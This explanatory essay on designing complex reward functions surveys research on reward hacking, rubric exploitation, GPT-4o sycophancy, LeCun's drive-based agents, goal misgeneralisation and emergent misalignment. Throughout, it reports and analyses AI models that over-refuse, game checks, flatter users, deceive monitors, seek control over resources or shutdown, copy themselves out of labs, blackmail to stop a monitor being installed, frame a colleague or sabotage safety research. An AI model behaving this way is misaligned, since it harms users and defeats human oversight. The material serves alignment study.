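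GRPO can cancel the weight given to one part of a reward because it normalizes the total rewards within each group of answers. Suppose a group has two wrong answers and only one is short. With a weight of 0.25 on length, the totals are 0 and 0.25. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into −0.707 and 0.707, the same values a weight of 1 would give. On hard problems, where whole groups of answers are often wrong, length therefore decides the comparison however small its weight.

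A better remedy is to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. Trained with GDPO under this condition, DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 57.7 percent of the AIME problems, more than before training, though 12.3 percent of its answers were too long. With GRPO under the same condition, it solved 53.3 percent, and 29.2 percent of its answers were too long. The condition also made the effect of changing the weight on length more predictable.

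### Paying a model to refuse

Even when every component of a reward has the right sign, the sizes of the components can teach the wrong behaviour. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that read both images and text to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward gave 3 points for refusing a risky question and subtracted 3 for answering it. It gave 1.5 points for answering a harmless question and subtracted 1.5 for refusing it.

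A model that can't tell whether a question is risky has to weigh the two kinds of mistake. If p is the probability that the question is risky, refusing has the higher expected reward when

3p − 1.5(1 − p) > −3p + 1.5(1 − p)

which means whenever p is more than one-third. The training set had 415 harmless questions and 234 risky ones, so 36 percent were risky. A model that ignored every picture and always refused would average about 0.12 points per question, and one that always answered would average −0.12. The reward also deducted 0.01 points per word, which favours a short refusal over a full answer. Yao and colleagues chose this imbalance deliberately, to see what training would do with it.

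Their second reward reduced these amounts and added up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. An answer that covers 49 percent of those words earns 3 × √0.49, or 2.1 points. Their third reward also gave points for naming things on a list of the picture's contents, and deducted points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged how often the trained models' answers were hacks, such as needless refusals and stock phrases. The table gives the percentages by model size, in billions of parameters.

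| Reward | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or refuse | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| With reference words | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| With reference words and picture contents | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but with the simplest reward, even the largest model answered 54.9 percent of the questions worse than it had before this training. Adding reference words reduced that share to 26.4 percent.

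The third reward used more information than the second, but models trained with it did slightly worse at every size. A model could earn the third reward's extra points by naming objects in the picture without using them to answer the question. The differences are 7 to 11 answers in a test of 320, so each is weak evidence on its own, but all four are in the same direction.

Yao and colleagues argue that the fault lay in matching words rather than in rewarding visual evidence. On questions about charts, they had Qwen3-VL-235B judge whether an answer was based on the picture, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. But this comparison changes the task as well as the checking method. Qwen3-VL-235B also both supplied the reward and judged the result, so the trained model may partly have learned to give answers that Qwen3-VL-235B rates highly.

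### The flattering GPT-4o

Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

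The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Adding a reward can have this effect even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the new reward scores the flattering one 1.5 points above the frank one. The sum then favours the flattering answer by half a point.

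Each change had looked useful on its own. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and it released the update. User ratings could not have revealed the problem because they were part of its cause.

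### Writing to the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways that models can exploit rubrics. A judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. A stronger judge helps only with the first problem. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when they applied the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original model's answers when they compared the two without a rubric.

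The rubric mainly rewarded answers for covering certain points, and penalised wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors much less. With the ibuprofen rubric, a model could get full marks by making the three expected points and then adding a page of doubtful claims about other drugs.

Errors by the judge are hard to study because developers rarely know what its biases are. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore build known biases into a judge and watch for when a model starts to exploit them. They compare biases by how easily a model discovers them and how much it can gain from them. They also test an agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs.

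*Rubric Dropout* looks for the same thing with a second judge. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge gives higher scores, but a gap that widens during training suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge in particular.

The method leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model doesn't keep training against the same rubric. This makes it riskier for the model to rely on one badly judged criterion, but it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar objection to all fixes applied during training, and repairs the rubrics before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises the criteria and their weights during training, in response to the model's mistakes, while trying to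 preserve what the original rubric required. Its reward is therefore not fixed, and developers have to trust the revisions as well as the original rubric.

### Where several components beat one

Rewards with several parts can still do better than a single score, especially when each part covers something the others miss. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that automatic checks for questions with definite answers, combined with rubrics for open-ended ones, outperformed either alone. In mathematics, a rubric can also penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

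Liu and colleagues got a clear benefit from adding a third reward component when training a model to write code. With GDPO, they first rewarded DeepSeek-R1-7B for passing tests and for keeping correct answers short. They then added a point for code that runs without crashing. On a set of competition problems, the share of programs that crashed fell from 13.2 to 2.5 percent, while the share of tests passed barely changed, from 65.8 to 65.6 percent. The share of answers that were too long rose slightly, from 14.3 to 15.8 percent.

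The difficulty of the training problems also matters. The mixtures that hurt DiffuCoder were used with hard problems. When Ouyang and colleagues used medium-difficulty problems, a mixture gave the best result on LiveCodeBench, 16.2 percent.

OpenAI's rules also worked better when combined with a preference score. When Mu and colleagues removed that score for safety-related prompts and left only the rules, the model refused slightly more legitimate requests. For a task like essay writing, they suggest using rules for instructions that are easy to check, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for qualities such as coherence.

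## Could built-in drives, like those of animals, govern an autonomous agent?

A chatbot gets its reward after it finishes an answer and a grader scores it. A household robot that runs for years rarely reaches such a clear endpoint, and nobody will be there to grade it. Animals in the same situation rely on innate drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. The fullest modern proposal for a hard-wired complex reward system would give a machine similar drives.

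### LeCun's Intrinsic Cost

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent with a cost module, which sums up the agent's discomfort in one number. The agent tries to keep this number low, so a cost is a negative reward. One part of the module, the Intrinsic Cost, is hard-wired. The other part, a critic, learns from experience to predict future values of the Intrinsic Cost.

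The Intrinsic Cost is a weighted sum of separate drives:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

Here, s is a state of the world, each IC on the right is the cost from one drive, and each u is a weight. For a robot, LeCun suggests that pain could measure dangerous heat or too much force on its body, and hunger could measure a low battery. A legged robot could have a lower cost when standing, so that it learns to walk. Curiosity would lead a robot into new situations, so that its world model learns from varied experience. Social drives would make it seek people's company and praise. They would also lower its cost when people nearby are happy and raise its cost when those people are in pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also mentions costs for wasting energy and for breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour.

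The agent uses these costs to plan. It estimates the current state and proposes a series of actions, and its world model predicts the states that would follow. The cost module scores each predicted state. The agent adds up the scores and adjusts the actions to lower the total, then carries out the first action or two and starts again. For familiar tasks, it can skip planning and use a reactive policy trained to copy the actions that planning would produce.

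This design should make the agent less prone to faking its reward, because it includes both remedies that Everitt and colleagues studied. The agent scores states of its world model rather than raw camera images, and it judges every plan with its current cost module.

LeCun wants the Intrinsic Cost to be immutable, to stop the agent from drifting into bad behaviour. But another module, the configurator, can change the weights on the drives so that the agent concentrates on different subgoals at different times. Suppose someone is standing between a robot and its charger. Waiting has a battery cost of 3, while pushing past has a battery cost of 1 and a cost of 4 for upsetting the person. With both weights at 1, waiting has the lower total cost, 3 compared with 5. If the configurator cuts the weight on upsetting people to 0.25 while the robot recharges, the total for pushing past falls to 2,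 so the robot pushes past even though neither drive has changed. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal.

Drives that concern a robot's body are much easier to hard-wire than drives that concern people. A gauge measures the battery's charge, so a line of code can turn the reading into a penalty. Human joy can't be read from a sensor this way, so a fixed drive would have to depend on what the agent has learned about recognizing it, just as a cleaning robot's reward depends on what the robot has learned about recognizing dust.

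### How hard is the cost to design?

LeCun writes that the design of the Intrinsic Cost determines the nature of the agent's behaviour, but he describes designing it as fairly easy. He calls it "considerably simpler" than programming every behaviour directly, because engineers only have to design an objective. He also expects it to be more robust, since an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change. His list of what the proposal still lacks includes the world model, the search for good actions, the memory and the configurator, but not the contents of the Intrinsic Cost. He adds that other problems will inevitably come up.

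The comparison with programming is fair, because the list of 21 reward components for Dota 2 is far shorter than a program specifying every move would be. But a short objective can still be wrong. About half of the participants in the Hungry-Thirsty study submitted a faulty reward function, even though it had only four numbers.

Some critics who claim that LeCun himself considers the problem hopeless have taken a remark of his out of context. The forum post *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable* quotes him as saying that the Intrinsic Cost is "an unknown function". He was describing ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the environment supplies the reward and the agent can discover it only by acting. He was contrasting this with his own design, where the cost is a known function and the agent can calculate how a change in its plan would affect it.

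### From drives to guardrails

LeCun's recent talks put less emphasis on animal drives. On a slide about the cost module, LeCun (2022) listed "hard-wired drives and behaviors". *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University (LeCun, 2026), still presents the 2022 architecture as the long-term vision, but the slides don't mention hunger, curiosity or empathy. Instead, the agent has a task objective, such as getting to Paris, and guardrail objectives that implement safety constraints. It searches for actions that accomplish the task and applies the guardrails to the states it predicts along the way. LeCun recommends this kind of planning in place of reinforcement learning, which he would use only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

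An agent with drives has its own aims even when nobody has given it a job, whereas an agent with a task objective can get its aim from its user. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses how this might work in chemistry, where a researcher would specify a property that a new compound should have and the program would search for the steps to produce it.

### A reward that people can revise

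*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes a reward that combines many signals but isn't fixed. Silver and Sutton, who also co-wrote *Reward is enough*, expect agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. They still think that maximising a single signal might produce broad intelligence, but acknowledge that this approach doesn't seem to suit an assistant that users can steer towards whatever they want.

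Some researchers would like rewards to measure the consequences of an agent's actions. For example, if people eat a cake and report whether they liked it, the agent can discover good recipes that an expert who only read them would fail to appreciate. Many other signals could serve as rewards, including exam results, energy consumption, profits and heart rates.

Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could select and combine these signals to suit each user. The network might compute the reward from heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps for someone who asks to get fitter, or from exam results for someone learning Spanish. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would use their reports to adjust the reward, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

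LeCun would lock the drives to prevent drift, while Silver and Sutton would keep the reward open to correction. In their example of an agent rewarded for making paperclips, signs of human concern would lead the system to change the reward before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. People similarly revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming those goals. Silver and Sutton write that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

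### Keeping several needs in balance

A reward for steps or profits always favours more of them, whereas a meal stops being rewarding once an animal is full. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin described this in the terms of reinforcement learning. Each bodily quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point, and D is the body's overall distance from its set points. The reward for each step is the reduction in that distance:

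r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose a robot's only need is electricity, and D is the square of its distance from the ideal charge. If it is 4 units short, gaining one unit reduces D from 16 to 9 and earns 7 points. If it is 1 unit short, the same gain earns 1 point, and at the ideal charge it loses a point. A unit of electricity therefore earns more when the robot's charge is lower, without anyone having to change a weight.

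Adding up the rewards shows what this agent is trying to achieve. If D₀ is the distance now, D₁ the distance one step later and so on, the return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

which equals

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it gets the highest return by staying as close as possible to its set points. It can't gain by starving itself to enjoy a bigger meal, whereas the cleaning robot could gain by tipping out dirt. With a γ of 0.99, drifting 1 unit away loses 1 point, and returning a step later earns back only 0.99.

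If the second distance were multiplied by the discount factor γ, this would be a potential-based reward, which can't change which policy is best. That is fine for a reward meant only to help the agent learn, but a drive is supposed to affect what the agent does.

Keramati and Gutkin also suggested that, because digestion is slow, animals estimate from taste how much a food will help. This would explain why food is less rewarding when it goes straight into the stomach. It also means that even a balanced drive can rely on a proxy, which an artificial sweetener can exploit.

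In 2023, Zack Dulberg and colleagues tested simulated agents with several such needs. Some agents learned a single value function for all their needs, while others had a separate learner for each need and combined the learners' preferences to choose an action. The agents with separate learners coped better when their surroundings changed or when they had more needs, partly because the competing needs led them to explore.

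In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose tested whether language models could keep quantities near a target over many steps. The models often did well at first, but in some runs they began to maximise a single quantity without limit, and they usually didn't recover. These models were following instructions and had not been trained on a reward like Keramati and Gutkin's. Telling a model to keep quantities in balance may therefore not be enough to make it do so, but the test leaves open how well a large model trained on such a reward would do.

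### What kind people prove

Animals show that many built-in drives can govern a body for a lifetime. Byrnes, who works on how to give brain-like AI acceptable motives, regards the human brain as a reinforcement learner. He places its reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and includes social instincts in it as well as hunger and pain. He acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how well the term "reinforcement learning" fits the brain. But some people are clever, ambitious and kind, so he concludes that some combination of drives and upbringing must be able to produce kindness in a capable agent.

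That is a good reason to think a solution exists, but it doesn't show what the solution is. People without compassion also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, so copying those drives would not make a machine compassionate. Even people with strong social instincts sometimes put themselves first.

Byrnes limits his argument to agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He thinks today's language models get much of their apparent decency from imitating human writing. An agent that learns from experience doesn't get decency this way. If it sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream. That gives it a reason to queue only if it wants ice cream too, and no reason to care whether the man gets any.

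### Why a hungry robot might seek control

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) starts with the drives that look most harmless. A robot with a hunger drive has a higher cost when its battery is low. If it can plan ahead, it may realise that the people who recharge it could one day decide not to. Controlling its own electricity would then lower its expected cost, so it has a reason to seek that control unless another drive outweighs it. Similarly, pain gives it a reason to guard against people who might damage it, and curiosity gives it a reason to guard against people who might leave it with nothing new to explore.

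A set point reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. Suppose the robot's owners forget to charge it one night in 100, which leaves it 10 units short and incurs a penalty of 100 points. The expected penalty is 1 point per night. If the robot secretly laid its own cable, which would fail only one night in 10,000, the expected penalty would drop to 0.01. The cable would therefore gain the robot 0.99 points a night, even though its target charge hasn't changed.

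Designers could leave out hunger, pain and curiosity, but Byrnes replies that an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that useful goals also give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. For example, an agent that wants to design a better solar cell can't do so once it is off. Designers could also treat their agents well, as good employers treat their staff, but employees usually have other motives, such as friendship and a wish to follow norms. Byrnes points out that good treatment doesn't make a sociopath kind, though a sociopath may act kindly while it is in their interest.

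The argument applies only to agents that can foresee such problems and do something about them. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans no further than the next room won't lay a cable. A good enough social drive could also outweigh the incentive, so a lot depends on whether designers can write one. In the example, a penalty of 1 point a night for deceiving the owners would be enough.

### A frozen judge of kindness

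LeCun describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes suggests a possible method, acknowledging that LeCun may have meant something else. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether the robot is in their company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. Engineers combine the ratings into a weighted average, with a negative weight for pain, and train a neural network to predict that average. They then freeze the network and install it in the Intrinsic Cost, much as Hibbard would have done with his happiness recogniser.

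This drive could fail even if the network always agreed with the human raters. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip until they are delirious enough to thank it for the drip. The AI would get the highest score for company, interaction, joy and praise, and no penalty for pain.

The agent also has a reason to look for images that fool the network, which was Yudkowsky's worry about Hibbard's recogniser. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI gets a good score from watching films of happy people, starts making its own, and then discovers that certain odd textures raise the score much further. LeCun's planner would be good at finding such images, because it can calculate how a small change in its actions would change the cost. Researchers use the same kind of calculation to make images that fool a classifier. The critic may also wrongly predict a low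 cost for a plan unlike anything the agent has tried.

If engineers kept retraining the network instead of freezing it, the agent might influence the raters' feedback, just as the child in Armstrong and colleagues' example influences the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

### A large choice of bad rewards

Silver and Sutton would let users correct the reward, and Byrnes has also criticised their plan. As he understands it, a network sets the weights on perhaps 100 measured signals, which together make up the reward. If every reward the network could produce this way would make a powerful agent dangerous, finding a better way to set the weights would not help.

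If an agent's fitness reward were based on its user's sleep and steps, a powerful enough agent could increase sleep by sedating the user and increase steps by forcing them to walk. Changing the weights on sleep and steps would only change how much time the user spent on each.

The conclusion depends on the premise that every available reward is bad, which Silver and Sutton need not accept. Their network also takes the user's conversations with the agent as input, so it could lower the reward for anything the user objected to. Byrnes says he may have misunderstood the details of their plan.

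But a user's objection can correct an agent only if the agent lets him make it. Byrnes expects trial and error to keep working for some time, because people can change the reward when an agent misbehaves, as designers could with the CoastRunners boat. He expects it to fail when an agent can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Such an agent might hide its aims until nobody could switch it off. Silver and Sutton's safeguard for the paperclip maker is to respond to signs of human concern, but an agent could also reduce those signs by keeping people from finding out what it is doing.

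### Punishing lies and punishing getting caught

Byrnes argues that adding a penalty for lying to the reward function would in practice penalise getting caught, because the function can penalise only the lies it detects.

Suppose that in training, the agent gains 2 points for each lie and loses 10 if someone notices it. The agent can avoid the losses by never lying, but it earns more on average by lying whenever the chance of discovery is below one in five. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers that threshold to one in 50, but the agent still gains from every lie that nobody notices.

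With better detection, fewer lies would earn a reward. That might be enough for a weak agent, but Byrnes doubts it would be for a very capable one. He expects such an agent to learn that secret misbehaviour is good and to apply this lesson more widely, for example by copying itself out of the laboratory if it could get away with it. He bases this prediction on how reinforcement learning works, not on an experiment with an agent that capable. But the difference between lying and getting caught doesn't depend on the prediction, because it arises whenever the reward function has less information than the agent.

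### Rewards that read the agent's thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on the agent's actions and the outside world, and not on what the agent is thinking. He says nearly all published reward functions are behaviourist, though curiosity rewards are an exception. He believes human social instincts are another exception and might be a model for AI.

Byrnes explains the idea using the fear of spiders. Evolution can build a brain circuit that detects a large spider in view, but not one that directly detects a nearby spider out of sight. If fear depended only on the first circuit, people would feel better as soon as they closed their eyes, just as a robot can improve its score by covering its camera. But they stay afraid, and Byrnes thinks this is because part of the brain has learned to recognise the thought of a nearby spider and produces a real negative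 reward in response.

His hypothesis about compassion is similar. Inborn circuits respond to human faces and voices. While they are active, a predictor learns which thoughts accompany another person's presence and feelings. When nobody is there, the predictor stops learning but still responds to thoughts, so bad news about a distant friend is painful. If it kept learning in the friend's absence, it might gradually stop responding to thoughts of the friend's suffering.

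People also enjoy imagining that those they admire would approve of them. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and feel a little pride each time. This can give them a reason to behave well even when nobody is watching.

An AI with a comparable reward would lose points for intending to deceive, whether or not anyone found out. In the example with the lie, if the intention carried a 10-point deduction, the AI would lose a net 8 points for every lie, including the ones people miss.

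Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build this. His account of the brain circuits is a sketch that still needs experimental evidence, including detailed maps of how the relevant neurons connect. The reward function would have to recognise deception in a learned model without labels, which is harder than finding the model's concept of dust. The agent might also learn to plan deception in a form that the reward function doesn't recognise. It could then fool the reward function, even though that function monitors the agent's thoughts, much as it could fool a person watching its behaviour.

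Engineers would also have to decide when the predictor, or the agent's motives, should stop changing. If the motives adapt too closely to the reward function, the agent will exploit the function's errors, but it may be left with crude or accidental motives if they stop adapting too soon. Byrnes thinks people could find suitable strengths for the drives only by testing, and a test environment will differ from the real world. An AI might end up with compassion for other AIs but none for humans. Byrnes believes a solution probably exists, but says nobody, including him, has a workable plan for a superintelligent agent.

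### Guardrails, borrowed judgement and upbringing

LeCun's guardrails restrain an agent more directly than learned penalties do. An agent that learns from penalties has to experience them, and its training may never include the situation where the restraint is needed. A planner checks each plan against its guardrails before acting, so it can follow a new one as soon as engineers install it.

However, the planner checks guardrails only against the outcomes it predicts, and someone still has to write the guardrails. If the rule is that nobody may be within a metre of a robot holding a knife, the robot can obey by locking the family out of the kitchen. LeCun calls guardrails both constraints and costs, but only a constraint would stop the robot from trading safety for speed. The reactive policy in the 2022 design also chooses actions without using the cost module, so guardrails would influence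 it only through the earlier plans it learned to copy.

Byrnes has sketched something similar to a guardrail, in which an agent prefers plans that produce many paperclips and also keep humans in control. The preference for human control has to cover the whole plan, because an agent that cared only about the final state could take control from people and give it back at the end. LeCun's planner could in principle check this at every predicted step, but it would need a program that can detect from a state whether humans are in control.

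In 2023 Roman Leventov responded to Byrnes's critique by proposing changes to LeCun's architecture. A language model would write, criticise and revise plans using approved texts on subjects such as ethics and science, and the agent would learn from the resulting plans. The Intrinsic Cost would then need to cover less, since nobody would have to write kindness as a formula. But the agent would depend on the language model's judgement, and would have to apply what it had learned to situations that the example plans didn't cover.

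Another objection is that innate drives get too much credit for how people turn out. LeCun is impressed that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but the teenager has already watched traffic for years, and people have spent more than a century adapting roads, signs and cars to human drivers. Kindness may likewise depend heavily on parents, schools, reputation and the law. An AI with a perfect copy of human drives might turn out badly without those influences.

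Byrnes replies that people learn from others largely because their drives make them want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, and avoid it if someone she despises does. He also points to evidence that inherited differences predict adult personality across a range of ordinary upbringings, although extreme neglect clearly matters. But that evidence comes from people who share most of their drives and grow up among other people. It can't show how well the same drives would work in a machine whose early experience was very different.

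Institutions also protect people from those whose drives don't make them kind. A dishonest accountant has to get past auditors who are about as clever as she is, and she can't copy herself. An AI might be able to outwit its auditors and make copies of itself, so it might need better motives than people do to be equally safe.

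## Would the right reward function give the agent the right goals?

Suppose the designers of a cleaning robot have solved every problem described so far. Their reward function gives a point for each piece of dirt that leaves the floor, and the robot can't earn points any other way. They train the robot in flats where all the dirt happens to be in the kitchen. A robot that looks for dirt and removes it earns every available point in these flats, and so does a robot that drives to the kitchen and sweeps the floor there. Both earn the same reward at every step, so the rewards can't determine which one the designers get.

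In a flat where the bedroom is dirty and the kitchen is clean, the second robot will sweep the kitchen. The reward function correctly gives it no reward for this, but only after the robot has acted. The robot chose its action using its policy, or by comparing plans with its value function, and it learned both in flats where the dirt was in the kitchen.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns a goal that fits the reward in training but not in new situations. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the terms closely related to reward hacking, but a reward-hacking agent scores high on the written reward function, while this robot scores nothing. The designers can't fix the robot by correcting its reward function, because that function is already correct.

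Adding components to the reward doesn't remove the problem. If the reward deducts 20 points for each broken object but the training flats contain nothing breakable, that component is zero at every step, and the robot learns exactly what it would have learned without it.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

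An agent that ignores the coin still often gets it by accident, because the coin lies in its path. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also compared the estimates of the agent's critic for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no detectable difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimates were highest just in front of it, but the policy took the agent straight through all 114 times the agent got there. Trained on the same correct reward, the critic had learned to value the wall and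 the policy had learned to go right. An agent that planned with this critic, as LeCun's design would, might have stopped at the wall, but it wouldn't have looked for the coin either.

In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. It had learned to pursue intermediate progress without being given a bonus for keys, and this had the same drawback as a badly chosen shaping reward.

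Sometimes the rewards an agent receives in training fit more than one goal equally well. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. This was the wrong choice if the designers cared about lines, but the agent's training rewards had never distinguished seeking lines from seeking yellow objects.

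### Varying the training

Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer in CoinRun when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to reach cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues needed to spread the cheese over a fairly large area before the agent stopped using the corner as a guide.

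Designers therefore can't tell in advance how much variety they need, and they have to know what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes an attempt to have the training program find the right levels. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that runs past coins has high regret on levels where the coin lies off its path, so a program that selects high-regret levels will train it on those. This works only if the program can generate such levels.

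Language models can make the same mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every reward was accurate, but the models learned to choose by position instead of correctness, and their behaviour also changed on data they had not trained on.

### Refusing a drug

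Byrnes thinks the clearest examples of goal misgeneralisation come from people. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. On his account, the brain's reward function would score the drug very highly, but the decision depends on the learned value function, which still scores taking the drug as bad because the person has never taken it. Some people go further and change the reward itself, as an alcoholic may do by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

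This is good for the person. But for a programmer who designed the reward function, it would mean the agent had rejected the reward and then edited the function to match its own values.

Byrnes gives a similar example for machines. Suppose an agent gets a point whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. It will probably come to want the button pressed, and may seize the button if it can. It won't necessarily want to open the wall and short the wire, even if it knows that this would produce the same reward. If it ever shorted the wire, its value function would update and it would want to do it again.

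### Does an agent aim at its reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the general argument in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward shapes an agent, he argued, but need not become what the agent wants. In a simple training method, the program changes the policy after each attempt by

learning rate × return × the direction that makes the actions taken more likely

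The return is only a multiplier here. A high return strengthens whatever led to the agent's actions, whether that was a wish for clean floors or a habit of turning left. A robot that has never overwritten its score has never been reinforced for doing so, so it may understand the trick but not want to use it.

If Turner is right, the order and context of rewards matter as much as the formula that assigns them. A robot that first trains in flats with dirty kitchens may come to favour kitchens so strongly that it rarely enters a bedroom, where it could earn the points that would correct this habit. Training with the same reward function but with the flats in a different order could produce a robot that looks for dirt everywhere.

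The opposing argument is that varied training eliminates most aims other than reward. An agent that always heads for the kitchen loses points once some flats have dirty bedrooms, but aiming for reward never loses points. A capable agent that can work out how each task is scored might therefore come to aim at the score.

With a perfect reward function, an agent that aims at the intended result can earn as much reward as one that aims at reward itself. Aiming at reward is an advantage only when the reward function has flaws. For example, if 5 of 100 training tasks are impossible but have checkers that an agent can fool, an honest agent earns at most 95 points, while one that aims to satisfy the checkers can earn 100.

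On this view, a complex reward is risky because the agent searches for every flaw in it. If each of 20 components has an independent 5 percent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one does. An agent driven by habits exploits only the flaws it came across in training, while one that plans for reward can also exploit others.

### When cheating spreads

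*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) tested what else a language model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers told a model how to pass coding tests without solving the problems, either in its prompt or by adding synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, to its earlier training. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where these tricks worked, and tested it in unrelated situations.

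The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved much more widely. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* calls this effect strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's evaluations, and lists three effective remedies: preventing the cheating, making safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt says that exploiting the tests is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheats but doesn't go on to misbehave more widely.

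In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce only part of this with publicly available models. Their reward gave 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for the right format. When the prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them anyway. When the models knew about the tricks only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

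The table shows how often, in percent, some of the worst models misbehaved in two tests. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor it. In the other, it could frame a human trader to gain more influence.

| Model | Source of the tricks | All tests | Stopping the monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | prompt | 4.1 | 18 | 4 |
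| Olmo 32B | prompt | 6.4 | 7 | 27 |
| Olmo 32B, first run | documents | 6.3 | 9 | 25 |
| Olmo 7B, first run | documents | 12.8 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, second run | documents | 10.0 | 10 | 39 |

For the models that learned from documents, most of the increase came from the test with the human trader. The score for Olmo 7B is harder to interpret because a version trained without any chance to cheat also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour.

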